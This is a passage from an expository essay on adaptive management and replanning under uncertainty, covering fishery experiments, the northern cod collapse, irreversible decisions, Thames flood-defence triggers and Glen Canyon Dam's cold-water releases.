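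Keesing and colleagues surveyed 100 sites in 2017 and concluded that the seabed had largely recovered, to within a few percent of its estimated condition before trawling. Fish biomass rose significantly in one area where trawling was still relatively heavy, but not in another where trawling had stopped in 1998. It fell farther west, mostly inside a marine park, for unknown reasons. The researchers suggest that the area without trawling never had much good habitat. If so, a simple comparison of open and closed areas would have led to the wrong conclusion about trawling, because the areas were different to begin with.

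### Objections to experimenting

Because experiments sacrifice yield, managers can estimate the loss first and run an experiment only if the information is worth more. On the North West Shelf, trials longer than about 15 years often failed this test. Australia also had little revenue to lose there, since the trawl fishery brought in only A$0.5 million a year in fees. Sainsbury doubted that closures on this scale would be feasible in many other fisheries.

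The quality of an estimate of this kind depends on its list of models. Sainsbury acknowledges that others might reasonably choose different models or starting probabilities and reach a different answer. His list left out Australian trawling, which turned out to matter within three years of the first closure.

Experiments can also damage what they are meant to protect. Fulton, Hatfield and colleagues (2006), in *Benthic habitat dynamics and models on Australia's North West Shelf*, found that trawling does most of its damage to the seabed within five years, while recovery may take 20 years or more. They had trouble matching their model to the observed recovery rates, so the recovery estimate is rough. But this gap in timing suggests that managers should experiment by closing trawled areas instead of opening untouched ones. An unnecessary five-year closure would mean five years of lost fishing,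 whereas five years of trawling in the wrong place could damage habitat for decades. Slow recovery also means that a short closure may show little improvement even if the habitat explanation is right.

Good controls are expensive. For a proposed experiment on the Great Barrier Reef, *Design of a large scale experiment for measuring effects of fishing* (Walters and Sainsbury, 1990) recommended at least eight clusters of reefs and at least ten years of work, at $0.71 million to $2.1 million a year. Using that many clusters, compared with only three zones on the North West Shelf, makes it less likely that one unusual reef will decide the result.

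Managers who can't afford this can still learn from changes they intend to make anyway. Sainsbury's example is a new rule on the mesh size of nets. Managers could test whether the rule works by, for instance, applying it in some areas a few years before others. If there is only one site, as with Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, managers have to try different actions one after another, and the weather may change between them.

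Even so, Williams and Brown found few successes after 40 years of adaptive management. Some managers avoid the riskier strategies that would teach them something, and others fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Many are unable or unwilling to keep monitoring for long enough. Williams and Brown accept that managers may reasonably skip the adaptive approach if they already know what to do, can't monitor the results or can't act on them. The third condition is easy to overlook, since an agency can run an excellent experiment and then find that its regulations don't let it use the results.

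### How much probing to approve

A planner following a policy designed to learn will sometimes deliberately choose an action with a lower expected yield than an available alternative. A reviewer who compares each action with the best immediate choice will count these probes as mistakes. But if the reviewer accepts learning as a sufficient reason, the planner can justify almost any unusual action, since it will teach something. Approval of the policy therefore has to specify how much probing the planner may do.

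In the ten-year example, the trial has an expected loss of 0.5, but half the time the manager gets 0 in the first year instead of 5. The reviewer should agree to the possible loss of 5 as well as the expected loss. A loss of 5 wouldn't show that the trial was a bad decision, but repeating the trial after that loss would be a bad decision because the manager would already have the answer. The approval should therefore be for a single year.

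The system's state when the planner probes also matters. In the version of the example system where u must stay between −1 and 1 and disturbances can reach 0.2, the policy u = −0.25x keeps x between −4 and 4 forever. If the planner may add nudges of up to 0.1 in either direction in any state, it has to reserve some of its control range to counter them, and the highest x it can safely hold falls from 4 to 3. If it may add them only when x is within 3.6 of zero, it can still probe in most states, and x never leaves the original range.

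The reviewer can enforce such a limit only if the planner reports each nudge separately from the rest of the action. At x = 2 the policy gives −0.5, so an action of −0.42 contains a nudge of 0.08 and is within the limit. Without that breakdown, the reviewer can't tell a nudge from an error in carrying out the policy.

Before a larger experiment, the reviewer can ask the planner to write down the competing models, their current probabilities and the action it would take after each possible result. On the North West Shelf, those actions would have been light trapping, heavy trapping or a return to trawling. If the planned action is the same after every result, the experiment can't improve the decision, and the reviewer can reject it without judging the science.

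## Late measurements and steps that cannot be undone

Planning a response to every possible result helps only if the result arrives in time and the response is still possible. A better optimizer can't remove these limits on replanning. Measurements may be late, too coarse or biased, and some actions take decades to carry out or can't be reversed.

### What a delay costs

In the example system, x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, the policy u = −1.2x holds the variance of x at 1, provided that the planner acts on the current x. Suppose instead that every reading is d steps old when it reaches the planner. The planner remembers its own actions since then, so it can calculate where x would be now without disturbances. But it doesn't know which disturbances have arrived in the meantime, and these have been growing by 20% a step. Even if the planner cancels everything it can predict, the variance of x is

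1 + 1.44 + 1.44² + … + 1.44^d.

| Age of the reading, in steps | Variance of x | Standard deviation of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 18.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 123 | 11.1 |

The fixed plan had the same variance after d + 1 steps. The two match because a planner whose readings are five steps old is in effect always following a fixed plan that it made five steps ago. Measuring more often doesn't help if each reading is still five steps old when it arrives.

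A planner that ignores its own recent actions does much worse. If it applies u = −1.2x to a reading one step old, and a single shock moves x from 0 to 10, the next values of x are 12, 2.4, −11.5, −16.7, −6.2, 12.6 and 22.6, and the swings keep widening. People make a similar mistake in an unfamiliar shower when they keep turning the tap before the hot water has arrived. A gentler correction would prevent the growing swings when the delay is one step, but with a delay of five steps, no fixed multiple of the old reading can keep x within bounds.

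### The least a planner must measure

Readings can also contain too little information. Suppose the planner knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval. Each step stretches the interval by 20%, whatever the planner does, because its action moves both ends by the same amount. The answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information, cuts the interval in half. R bits per step divide it by 2^R, so the planner can keep the interval from growing only if 2^R is at least 1.2. To shrink it, the planner needs

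R > log₂(1.2) ≈ 0.263 bits per step.

One bit every third step is enough, because the interval grows by a factor of 1.73 in three steps and the bit then halves it. If the bit comes only every fourth step, the interval grows by a factor of 2.07 before each halving, so it still grows overall.

This is the simplest case of the data-rate theorem. Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, and separately Girish Nair and Robin Evans, proved general versions of it. For a system with several variables, the minimum data rate is the sum of the logarithms of the growth factors of all the parts that grow when left alone. As *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) explains, nothing else about the system affects this minimum. Parts that settle by themselves, like the soil in a garden, add nothing. Put another way, the planner needs at least one bit in the time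 an error takes to double, which is 3.8 steps in the example.

The minimum only prevents x from growing without limit, and the planner needs more than that to keep x close to its target. The next table assumes disturbances of up to 0.2 in either direction and no limit on u.

| What the planner learns | Range in which it can keep x |
|---|---|
| The exact x at every step | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| One bit every step | −0.5 to 0.5 |
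| One bit every second step | −1.6 to 1.6 |
| One bit every third step | −5.4 to 5.4 |
| One bit every fourth step | no limit |

*Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that a planner facing unknown disturbances or slow communication needs at least as many bits as one that faces neither. A planner unsure of the growth factor needs more bits too, because this uncertainty also widens the interval.

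Most monitoring programs in fisheries and wildlife are well above this minimum, since even a rough annual count supplies several bits. The theorem is more useful as a warning about cuts to monitoring. An unstable system requires a minimum rate of information, which depends on how fast errors grow, and better planning cannot reduce it. Only correct information counts toward that minimum.

### A gauge that reads too high

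A bias stays the same from one reading to the next, unlike the random measurement errors in the earlier example. If the gauge always reads 5 too high, the policy u = −1.2x holds the real x at about −6, while the gauge shows −1, which looks nearly on target.

Canada's northern cod fishery had a bias of this kind. The fish live off Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, where fishermen caught an average of about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. Foreign trawlers then raised the catch to a peak of 800,000 tonnes in 1968. According to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*, the harvestable stock fell by 82% between 1962 and 1977. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and began to manage the recovery.

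Each year scientists estimated the stock, and the catch limit was meant to produce a fishing mortality of about 0.2, which removes roughly 18% of the fish that are large enough to catch. The limit rose from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 tonnes in 1984 and stayed there through 1988. An independent panel's report, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990), later found that the real fishing mortality had been at least double the target since 1977. By the end of the period it was 0.45 or higher, which removes about 36% of the fish a year.

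Much of the error came from using the fishing fleet's catch rates to estimate the stock. Scientists combined surveys by research vessels with the commercial trawlers' catch per hour, assuming that trawlers catch more per hour when there are more fish. But Canadian crews were new to the offshore fishery, and their efficiency rose sharply between 1980 and 1985. The scientists counted this improvement as growth in the stock. The panel showed the size of the effect by estimating the 1988 mortality from different periods in the same catch records. The estimate was 0.34 using all the years from 1978. It was 0.57 starting in 1985, after most of the learning was over, and 0.45 starting in 1986 or 1987.

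Other errors also made the stock look larger than it was. A research survey in 1986 found unusually many cod, probably because its timing had changed. The assessments appear to have left out fish that crews caught and threw back dead, which the panel thought could easily exceed 30,000 tonnes a year. Several good years for young fish did make the stock grow until 1984, so the forecasts seemed to be coming true. After that, its total weight held steady while the number of young fish fell. Inshore fishermen, whose catches were shrinking despite more boats and gear, had been saying for years that something was wrong. They commissioned their own study in 1986 or 1987, which, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*, suggested that the government was overestimating the stock by more than 100%.

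In early 1989 government scientists, using a new method and two more years of data, concluded that the catch limit had to fall by half to meet the target. The fisheries minister lowered it by 12%, to 235,000 tonnes, and appointed the panel. In February 1990 the panel asked for an immediate cut in mortality to 0.30 and then, as soon as feasible, to 0.20. It still saw no immediate threat to the survival of the stock.

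By 1992 only about 1% of the original cod stock was left, according to *The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (2015), a post on the economist's blog Pannell Discussions. The catch limit first set for that year was higher than the previous year's total catch, so it restrained nobody. In July the government closed the fishery. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) reports that about 30,000 people lost their jobs and that the closure, which was supposed to be temporary, lasted 32 years.

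### The rule, the data or the willingness to act

The target itself was probably sound. The panel called it conservative and thought the stock would have grown significantly if managers had met it. A later modelling study, described in Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?*, found that careful management after 1977 could have supported catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year.

Until 1988 the main fault was in the data. A catch of 266,000 tonnes is 18% of a stock of 1.48 million tonnes and 36% of a stock half that size. Managers who believed the larger figure when the smaller one was correct could follow the rule exactly and still take twice the intended share. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, add that optimistic long-term forecasts did slower damage by encouraging people to build more fishing capacity than the stock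 could support.

It is less certain how much of the error came from the trawlers' catch rates. *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse* points out that scientists had not checked all the supposed lessons of the collapse against the data, and it tests this one by re-estimating the stock.

From 1989 the main problem was unwillingness to act. The scientists' advice implied a limit of about 133,000 tonnes, half of 266,000, but the new limit was about 100,000 tonnes higher. The earlier bad data had made it easier to override the rules. A decade of rising estimates had led to the expansion of the fleet and the processing plants, and the scientists who now asked for a drastic cut had been wrong before.

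Some put more of the blame on politics from the start. Chisholm argues that politicians deliberately misread weak science to justify high catches, and a parliamentary committee concluded in *Northern cod* (House of Commons of Canada) that mismanagement was the major factor in the overfishing. Researchers still disagree about how much environmental change contributed to the final collapse, according to *Who Took the Fish from the Goddamn Water?* (The Independent). If it contributed a lot, even the recommended cut might have come too late.

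The rule's weakness was that it left no room for a wrong estimate. A manager who thought the estimate might be twice the true stock could have set the catch at 9% of the estimate instead of 18%. This would have limited the catch to 18% of the true stock if the estimate was double, but given up half the catch, at least in the short run, if the estimate was right.

Canada now has more of this margin. In June 2026 the government raised the catch limit from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, a total harvest rate of 12% (Government of Canada, *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). If the stock were half the estimate, the real rate would be 24%, well below that of the late 1980s. The margin may be needed. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) gives a 70% probability that the stock is in the "healthy zone", and the 95% interval for the spawning stock runs from 1.4 to 3.7 times the level that counts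 as critically low. Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* that the new status comes largely from redrawn thresholds and an upward revision of the estimate, with little increase in the number of cod.

### When to wait before an irreversible step

A replanner corrects mistakes by acting differently next time, but it cannot do this if the first action removed the alternatives. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers when to develop wild land that nobody can restore afterward. Claude Henry reached similar conclusions the same year.

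Suppose a government can dam a valley now, or leave it wild and decide again in the next period. The dam yields 6 in each period. The wild valley yields 4 in the first period. In the second it yields either 0 or 12, with equal probability, and the government learns which before it decides again.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
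| Wait, then build whatever happens | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Never build | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Wait, then build only if the valley is worth 0 | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Building now beats every plan that fixes both decisions in advance, but it loses to the policy in the last row. The advantage of waiting comes from being able to use the information. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, since the table compares only averages.

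*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two ways economists measure this advantage. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth if the valley stays wild in the first period, here 13 − 10 = 3. The option value that investors usually calculate is the net gain from waiting instead of building at once, here 13 − 12 = 1. Confusing the two can lead to double counting or to waiting too long, because a quasi-option value of 3 doesn't mean that the government should pay 3 to wait, since it has already given up 2 by going without the dam for a period.

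The result depends on several assumptions. If the information had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, waiting would be worth 11.5, and the government should build. Waiting is better only if the chance exceeds two-thirds. If the government could remove the dam at no cost, it should build now, learn the valley's value and then decide whether to keep the dam, for a total of 15. If the government could learn the value only by building, as the fishery managers could learn about trapping only by changing how they fished, it would learn nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, adds that some of the conclusions change when the government can develop part of the land.

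Waiting can also be irreversible. Suppose the only company able to build the dam will leave after the first period. Then waiting means never building, and the value of waiting falls from 13 to 10. Waiting may still look cautious because nothing visible happens.

Arrow and Fisher's argument favored the large cut in the cod catch in 1989, because the fleet could have caught the spared fish a year later but could not have put back fish it had already caught. Keeping the catch high while a panel studied the question looked like waiting for better information, which shows how easily people can apply the argument the wrong way round.

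The cut also did irreversible harm. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be as hard to reverse as the damage it prevents. A fish plant that closes may not reopen, and its workers may move away. Forward describes a plant in Port Union that had about 1,000 employees before the closure and 200 when it reopened to process shrimp. When both choices rule out later options, the planner needs a forecast to compare what would be lost under each and how likely the loss is.

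### Planning the next barrier for the Thames

Some steps are reversible in principle but take so long that planners must start them before knowing whether they are needed. Flood defenses are the usual example. According to ClimateChangePost, the Dutch took about half a century to complete the dikes, dams and storm surge barriers they began after a disastrous flood.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to plan such works without committing to a single forecast. The planner lists the possible actions and works out the conditions under which each will no longer meet the objective, called its adaptation tipping point. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date, which is earlier if the climate changes quickly. The planner then draws a diagram like a metro map, on which each action is a line that ends at its tipping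 point and stations show where one can change to another line. A route through the map is a pathway. Finally, the planner chooses what to monitor and sets triggers for preparing the next action.

The map also shows which early actions rule out later ones. Haasnoot and colleagues apply it to the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water. As the sea rises, managers can let the lake rise too, or use large pumps to keep it at its present level. A higher lake would also store more water for droughts, so if they choose the pumps, they lose that way of increasing the supply. The case is a simplified illustration. It shows that people can draw such a map for a real problem, but it does not show that the resulting plan works.

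London has used a plan of this kind, Thames Estuary 2100, since 2012. It protects 1.42 million people and £321 billion of residential property, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. Its thresholds include an average of 50 closures a year of the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river that closes against high tides. The plan also sets thresholds for the water level that has a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year. These are 6.5 meters above the national zero level at the barrier and 5.24 meters at Southend, near the river's mouth. Engineers must finish the next improvements before the estuary reaches these thresholds, as the London Climate Change Partnership (2021) explains.

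Closures are limited because the gates need maintenance. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* warns that if the gates close too often, they become less reliable because crews can't maintain them properly. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open for moderately high tides.

The agency reviewed the plan after about ten years and changed some of the dates:

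| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade ready | 2070 | 2070 |

According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the sea was rising at the rates the original plan had anticipated, so the review kept the 2070 date. But the barrier was closing more often, which made the upstream walls more urgent. The review also allowed 30 years instead of 20 between choosing a replacement and needing it. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that all the options for the barrier stay open until the replacement is chosen.

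An outside commentator in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* was fairly confident that the present Thames Barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only if the Environment Agency closed it less often for river floods, improved its forecasts and raised London's walls. If that is right, a decision in 2040 would leave 10 or 20 years to build whatever is chosen, which may not be enough. The agency plans another review in 2030.

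### Where to put a trigger

If an action takes time, its trigger has to come well before the limit:

trigger = limit − expected change during detection, decision and construction.

Detection alone can take years, because the number of barrier closures varies with the weather and the agency has to average several years to see the trend. If closures rise by two a year, a ten-year average is nine below the current number. A trigger set at an average of 50 would then go off when the barrier was already closing 59 times a year.

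A hypothetical city has defenses that are adequate until the sea has risen 60 cm. Confirming the trend takes 5 years, choosing a design takes 5 years and building it takes 20, for a total lead time of 30 years.

| Sea level rise per year | Rise during the 30 years | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 12 cm | 48 cm |
| 8 mm | 24 cm | 36 cm |
| 12 mm | 36 cm | 24 cm |

The last row is not extreme. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) gives a possible rise in the estuary of 1.15 meters by 2100, which would average more than 11 mm a year over a century.

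Setting the trigger too high or too low does harm. If the city sets it at 48 cm and the sea rises by 12 mm a year, the sea reaches the limit 10 years after the trigger, and the city then waits another 20 years for its new defenses. If the city sets it at 24 cm and the sea rises by only 4 mm a year, work starts 60 years too early. The city pays for the defenses decades before it needs them and loses the chance to use what people learn in the meantime to design better ones.

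The city can reduce both risks by recalculating the trigger at every review from the latest estimate of the rate. It can also shorten the lead time by designing the works and reserving the land in advance, which costs far less than building. If this saves 5 years, the trigger at 12 mm a year moves from 24 to 30 cm. The Thames plan, for example, safeguards land for future defenses until 2035, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management Team 2100 programme*.

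In a system that amplifies errors, even a short delay between measuring and braking uses up most of the distance to the limit. In the trap, where u must stay between −1 and 1, full braking has to start by the time x reaches 5. Suppose the planner is pushing at +1 and the brakes take effect three steps after a reading. Starting from 0.79, x goes to 1.94, then 3.33, then 5. The planner therefore has to trigger braking at 0.79, less than a sixth of the limit. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the limit drops to 4 and the trigger point falls below zero, so a planner still pushing at x = 0 has already waited too long.

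A planner that replans still needs long-range forecasts when measurements arrive late or steps cannot be undone, because it must know roughly what will happen before it can next act effectively. If a barrier takes 30 years to complete, the forecast must cover at least those 30 years. For an action that nobody can undo, such as building a dam or an AI agent deleting the only copy of a file, the forecast must extend as far as the consequences. A terminal condition can replace part of the forecast, but only if somebody already knows which states will be safe.

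Such a forecast doesn't have to predict the exact path. London's planners need to know only how fast the sea could plausibly rise before a new barrier is ready, not the water level on a given day in 2065. A reviewer can leave most of a replanner's forecasts unexamined, since the next measurement will correct them. But forecasts that set the date for an irreversible or slow step deserve a separate review, because a measurement may reveal an error too late for anyone to act on it.

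## When the rule calls for action: triggers, discretion and the record

Even a well-placed trigger has no effect unless somebody acts when a measurement reaches it, and by then that person may have reasons to do something else. Managers at Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon, have run flow experiments and monitored the results for decades. In the summer of 2026 they decided not to release cold water, although the river had passed a temperature that had led them to do so in each of the two previous years.

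### Who decides at Glen Canyon Dam

The federal Bureau of Reclamation operates the dam, which holds back Lake Powell. The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 requires the Secretary of the Interior to run the dam in a way that protects and improves the national park downstream. The Secretary must also follow the laws and treaties that divide the river's water among seven states and Mexico.

Scientists at the Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center, a federal laboratory, do much of the measuring. A technical group reviews their results and advises the Adaptive Management Work Group, which has 25 seats for tribes, states, environmental groups, anglers, river guides, buyers of the dam's electricity and government agencies. The Work Group's charter, reprinted in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Work Group Meeting* (2026), limits it to giving advice, and the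 Secretary makes the decisions.

The program does run experiments. In the summers of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2022, the dam released water at a steady rate on weekends so that insect eggs laid along the waterline wouldn't dry out. Scientists expected this to increase midges, an important food for fish. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*, the releases in the first three summers may have increased caddisflies, but midges did not become more common.

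### Floods when there is enough sand

The dam traps sand that would otherwise rebuild the canyon's beaches. Most new sand below the dam arrives when storms flood a tributary, the Paria River. If the dam then releases a large flood for a few days, the water lifts sand from the riverbed and leaves it on the banks. The trigger for these floods is therefore the amount of new sand, and the bureau may plan one once enough has arrived.

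Under a protocol adopted in 2012, the bureau released high flows in November 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. The next came in April 2023, when releases peaked at about 1,120 cubic meters per second. A 2024 decision made the trigger more flexible. The bureau now counts sand over a full year instead of half a year, and if it skips a flood, it can carry the sand over into the next year's count.

Floods did not become more frequent. Officials ruled out a flood in spring 2025 because of work on the dam and in the river (Loomis, 2025, *Feds won’t flood the #GrandCanyon this spring*). The Bureau of Reclamation then skipped the fall flood, largely because government funding had lapsed. In May 2026 the planning team discussed a 12-hour flood for June but was divided, partly because the flood would have overlapped with another experiment.

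Each of these reasons may have been sound, but sand left on the riverbed keeps washing downstream, even if the bureau can carry it over in its accounts. According to minutes published by the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), high flows have generally built up sandbars, but the sand high on the banks is declining because floods are infrequent and erosion continues. The bureau produced these minutes, and those of the May meeting, with AI and warns that they may contain errors.

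### Cooling the river in 2024 and 2025

The cold-water releases began as a response to an invasion by smallmouth bass. The bass, which people introduced upstream for sport fishing, eat young native fish such as the threatened humpback chub. For decades the dam released water too cold for the bass to breed in, but as drought lowered Lake Powell, its warm surface layer sank toward the turbine intakes. *Declining reservoir elevations following a two-decade drought increase water temperatures* (2025) links the lower lake level both to a warmer river and to more fish passing through the dam. Smallmouth bass reproduced below the dam for the first time in 2022.

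The dam also has outlets about 30 meters below the turbine intakes. Mixing their cold water with the warm water from the turbines cools the river without changing how much water the dam releases over a month or a year. But the deep outlets have no generators, so water released through them produces no electricity.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Supplement to the 2016 Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* (2024) set the trigger at three consecutive days above 15.5 °C. Bass begin to spawn after several days at about 16 °C. In 2024 the bureau applied the trigger at river mile 61, which is 61 miles below the Lees Ferry landing and about 77 miles below the dam.

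The *LTEMP SEIS Cool Mix Flow Summary Report* (Mihalevich and Hines, 2025) describes how staff ran the releases. On Mondays, the agency that sells the dam's power drew up two to four hourly schedules for the coming week. On Tuesdays, the bureau tested them in models of the river, using a 16-day weather forecast. The two agencies chose a schedule on Wednesday, the bureau issued the order on Thursday, and the dam switched to the new schedule on Saturday. This was receding-horizon control, with a horizon of about two weeks and a new plan every week.

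The measurements were late at first because staff had to collect the readings at mile 61 by hand. On June 28, the newest reading was ten days old. When staff downloaded the next batch in the first week of July, they found that the river had already met the trigger. The cold releases started on July 9 and lasted 133 days.

The river at mile 61 was above 15.5 °C on 29 days in 2024, about half of them before the releases began. Without the releases, it would have been above that temperature on about 135 days, according to a model estimate. The river was that warm on 156 days in 2022 and 152 in 2023. About a third of the river's flow bypassed the turbines, and replacement electricity cost $18.97 million, or roughly $180,000 for each warm day avoided.

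In late October, the forecasts suggested that mile 61 would stay cool without the releases, so the bureau could have stopped them under the original rule. But water from the turbines was still above 18 °C, warm enough for bass to spawn near the dam, and experts from four of the five agencies on a panel were concerned about stopping. The Secretary's representative moved the target to the stretch just below the dam, and the releases continued until mid-November. Here discretion protected the fish better than the original rule would have.

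The bureau used the same discretion to spend less in 2025. It applied the trigger at mile 30, started in earnest on August 12 and planned to stop by October 20.

| Year | Target location | Cold releases | Replacement electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mile 61, then just below the dam | July 9 to mid-November | $19 million |
| 2025 | Mile 30 | August 12 to October 20 at the latest | $6.5 million |
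| 2026, as proposed | Mile 15 | From the trigger to October 20 | $24–25 million (estimate) |

Crews found no bass born in 2024 or 2025. This is good evidence, though not proof, that the releases worked. The same stretch had produced many young bass in the two warm years before, and cold water is known to hinder spawning. But crews were also removing bass during this period, and in 2025 the government reshaped a warm backwater where bass had bred. Small fish are also hard to find in parts of the river, as the bureau acknowledged in its 2024 decision. Older bass survived, and crews caught five in more than 20 days of sampling in spring 2026.

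### The river passes the trigger in 2026

By May 2026, Lake Powell was about 24% full, and forecasters expected the spring and early summer inflow to be 13% of average. The planning team compared 33 release scenarios, and most members favored a third year of cold-water releases. The Secretary's decision was due within weeks because models projected that the river would reach the trigger in early or mid-June. Fortune (2026) described the choice as one between conservation and ratepayers' electricity costs.

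In July, KJZZ (2026) reported that the river was warm enough for the releases but that the bureau had announced nothing. On August 6 the bureau told the work group there would be no releases. By then the river below the dam was at about 20.5 °C and had regularly exceeded the threshold for more than a month, according to the Associated Press (2026). For several weeks, not deciding had therefore had the same effect on the river as refusing.

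In an email, the bureau's regional director, Wayne Pullan, cited "significant hydropower generation concerns under already strained system conditions". Lake Powell was close to the level at which the dam can no longer generate power. Skipping the cold releases saved no water, because they don't change the total released, but it kept the dam from losing more electricity when it was already producing less. Utilities that buy this electricity said they would have spent millions of dollars on replacement power that was less likely to be renewable. The 2024 releases had also drained a federal fund that pays for work on the dams, so managers had postponed investments.

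Pullan said the agencies would instead catch more bass, alter more backwaters and work on permanent structures. The conservation group American Rivers replied that cold water had proved the most effective method. It also worried that the warm river could kill the trout near Lees Ferry. At the May meeting, several people had argued that it was unfair to blame the experiments for the lost power, because the falling reservoir had caused most of it.

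Whether the refusal was a good decision depends on how much skipping the releases raises the chance of a permanent bass population and how much damage that population would do, both of which are hard to estimate. Suppose skipping saves $25 million and makes a permanent population 10 percentage points more likely. It is then worthwhile only if the damage would be less than $250 million. If the increase is 50 percentage points, the limit falls to $50 million. The bureau itself had warned that once bass establish themselves, control would be "difficult, expensive, and likely unsuccessful", so waiting a year to see what happens may be irreversible.

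The refusal didn't break the bureau's rule. The decision selected the cold releases for 2024, but for later years the bureau said only that it "may consider" them and the other options it had studied. From 2025 onward, reaching the 15.5 °C trigger started a discussion but didn't oblige anyone to release water.

This was not an isolated choice. Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, reported in September that conditions had reached the scientific thresholds for releases that would benefit both wildlife and recreation, but that the administration had decided against making the releases. The agencies had measured the river, updated their models and replanned, but there was no commitment to act on the result.

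### Ten years of law, two years of operations

Two weeks after refusing the cold releases, the government applied a similar mixture of rule and discretion to the whole river. The guidelines for sharing water from Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the large reservoir downstream, were about to expire, and the seven states had failed to agree on new ones. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework that permits a broad range of operations. Within it, the government adopted guidelines for only 2027 and 2028 and will write later ones as conditions develop.

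This legal arrangement is close to a receding horizon. The framework defines what operators may do for ten years, much as a controller has a fixed set of allowed actions, while the detailed commitments cover two years. But an MPC controller also makes provisional plans for its later actions, whereas the detailed guidelines stop after 2028 and people must predict for themselves what the next ones will require.

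The argument for the short commitment is strong. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the river's natural flow over the last seven years at 32% below the 20th-century average. Detailed rules based on that average would allocate water that no longer exists. The department also wanted to leave room for agreements among the states.

But two years is short for a farmer choosing whether to plant an orchard, or a city considering a new pipeline. H2O Radio's *Is It Finally Time for Glen Canyon Dam to Go?* (2026) reports that the guidelines require Arizona, Nevada and California to cut their water use by more than a million acre-feet (1.2 billion cubic meters) a year, and that critics accuse the government of sacrificing farmers and other water users to keep one dam working. Nevada has gone to court, and Arizona has joined the litigation. The research group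 concludes that the system for adapting to changing conditions has collapsed and that judges are taking over from negotiators.

### How often managers finish the loop

Few adaptive management programs get as far as Glen Canyon's did. In *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007), Carl Walters, who helped invent the method, reviewed more than 100 attempts to use it. He considered most of them failures because managers never carried out an experiment. The few experiments they did carry out had serious monitoring problems. He blamed some of the same obstacles as Williams and Brown, and also a shortage of people willing to do the work of leading such a program.

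In *Adaptive management of biological systems*, Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles, only 61 of which claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data to support them. Even those 13 differed greatly in whether they used a conceptual model, continued monitoring or compared different actions.

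Walters asked whether managers had run an experiment, and Westgate and colleagues asked whether they had published data, so neither count measures how often the method improves a fishery or a forest. A successful agency may put its results in its own reports, where a search of journals would miss them, while managers whose projects fail may publish nothing. The first bias would make the method look less successful than it is, the second would make it look more successful, and it is hard to tell which is larger.

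*Adaptive management: where are we now?* (Rist, Campbell and Frost, 2013) found that more than half of the studies that reported using adaptive management claimed success, but none of them quantified its benefits or costs against a possible alternative. Without that comparison, it is hard to credit the method for a recovery, as it was with the ducks.

*Effectiveness of population-based recovery actions for threatened southern mountain caribou* (Lamb and colleagues, 2024) compares recovery measures in western Canada using 51 years of data on 40 herds. Governments had tried several measures, including killing wolves, feeding caribou and keeping pregnant females in pens, and the mix differed from herd to herd. Reducing the number of wolves was the only measure that consistently helped by itself. Lamb and colleagues estimated that all the measures together had left 52% more caribou in 2023 than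 there would have been without them.

That estimate depends on a simulation of what would have happened if managers had done nothing. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning. Measuring that would require comparing managers who revised their choices as evidence arrived with others who picked one action at the start and kept to it.

The cold-water program does fairly well by the standards of all three reviews. The bureau ran the experiment, published its monitoring results, and estimated both the warm days avoided and the cost of the lost electricity. The program still stopped for at least a year, after producing unusually clear results. The usual remedies for adaptive management, such as better monitoring and more experiments, would not have prevented the stoppage.

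### Postponing the hard choice

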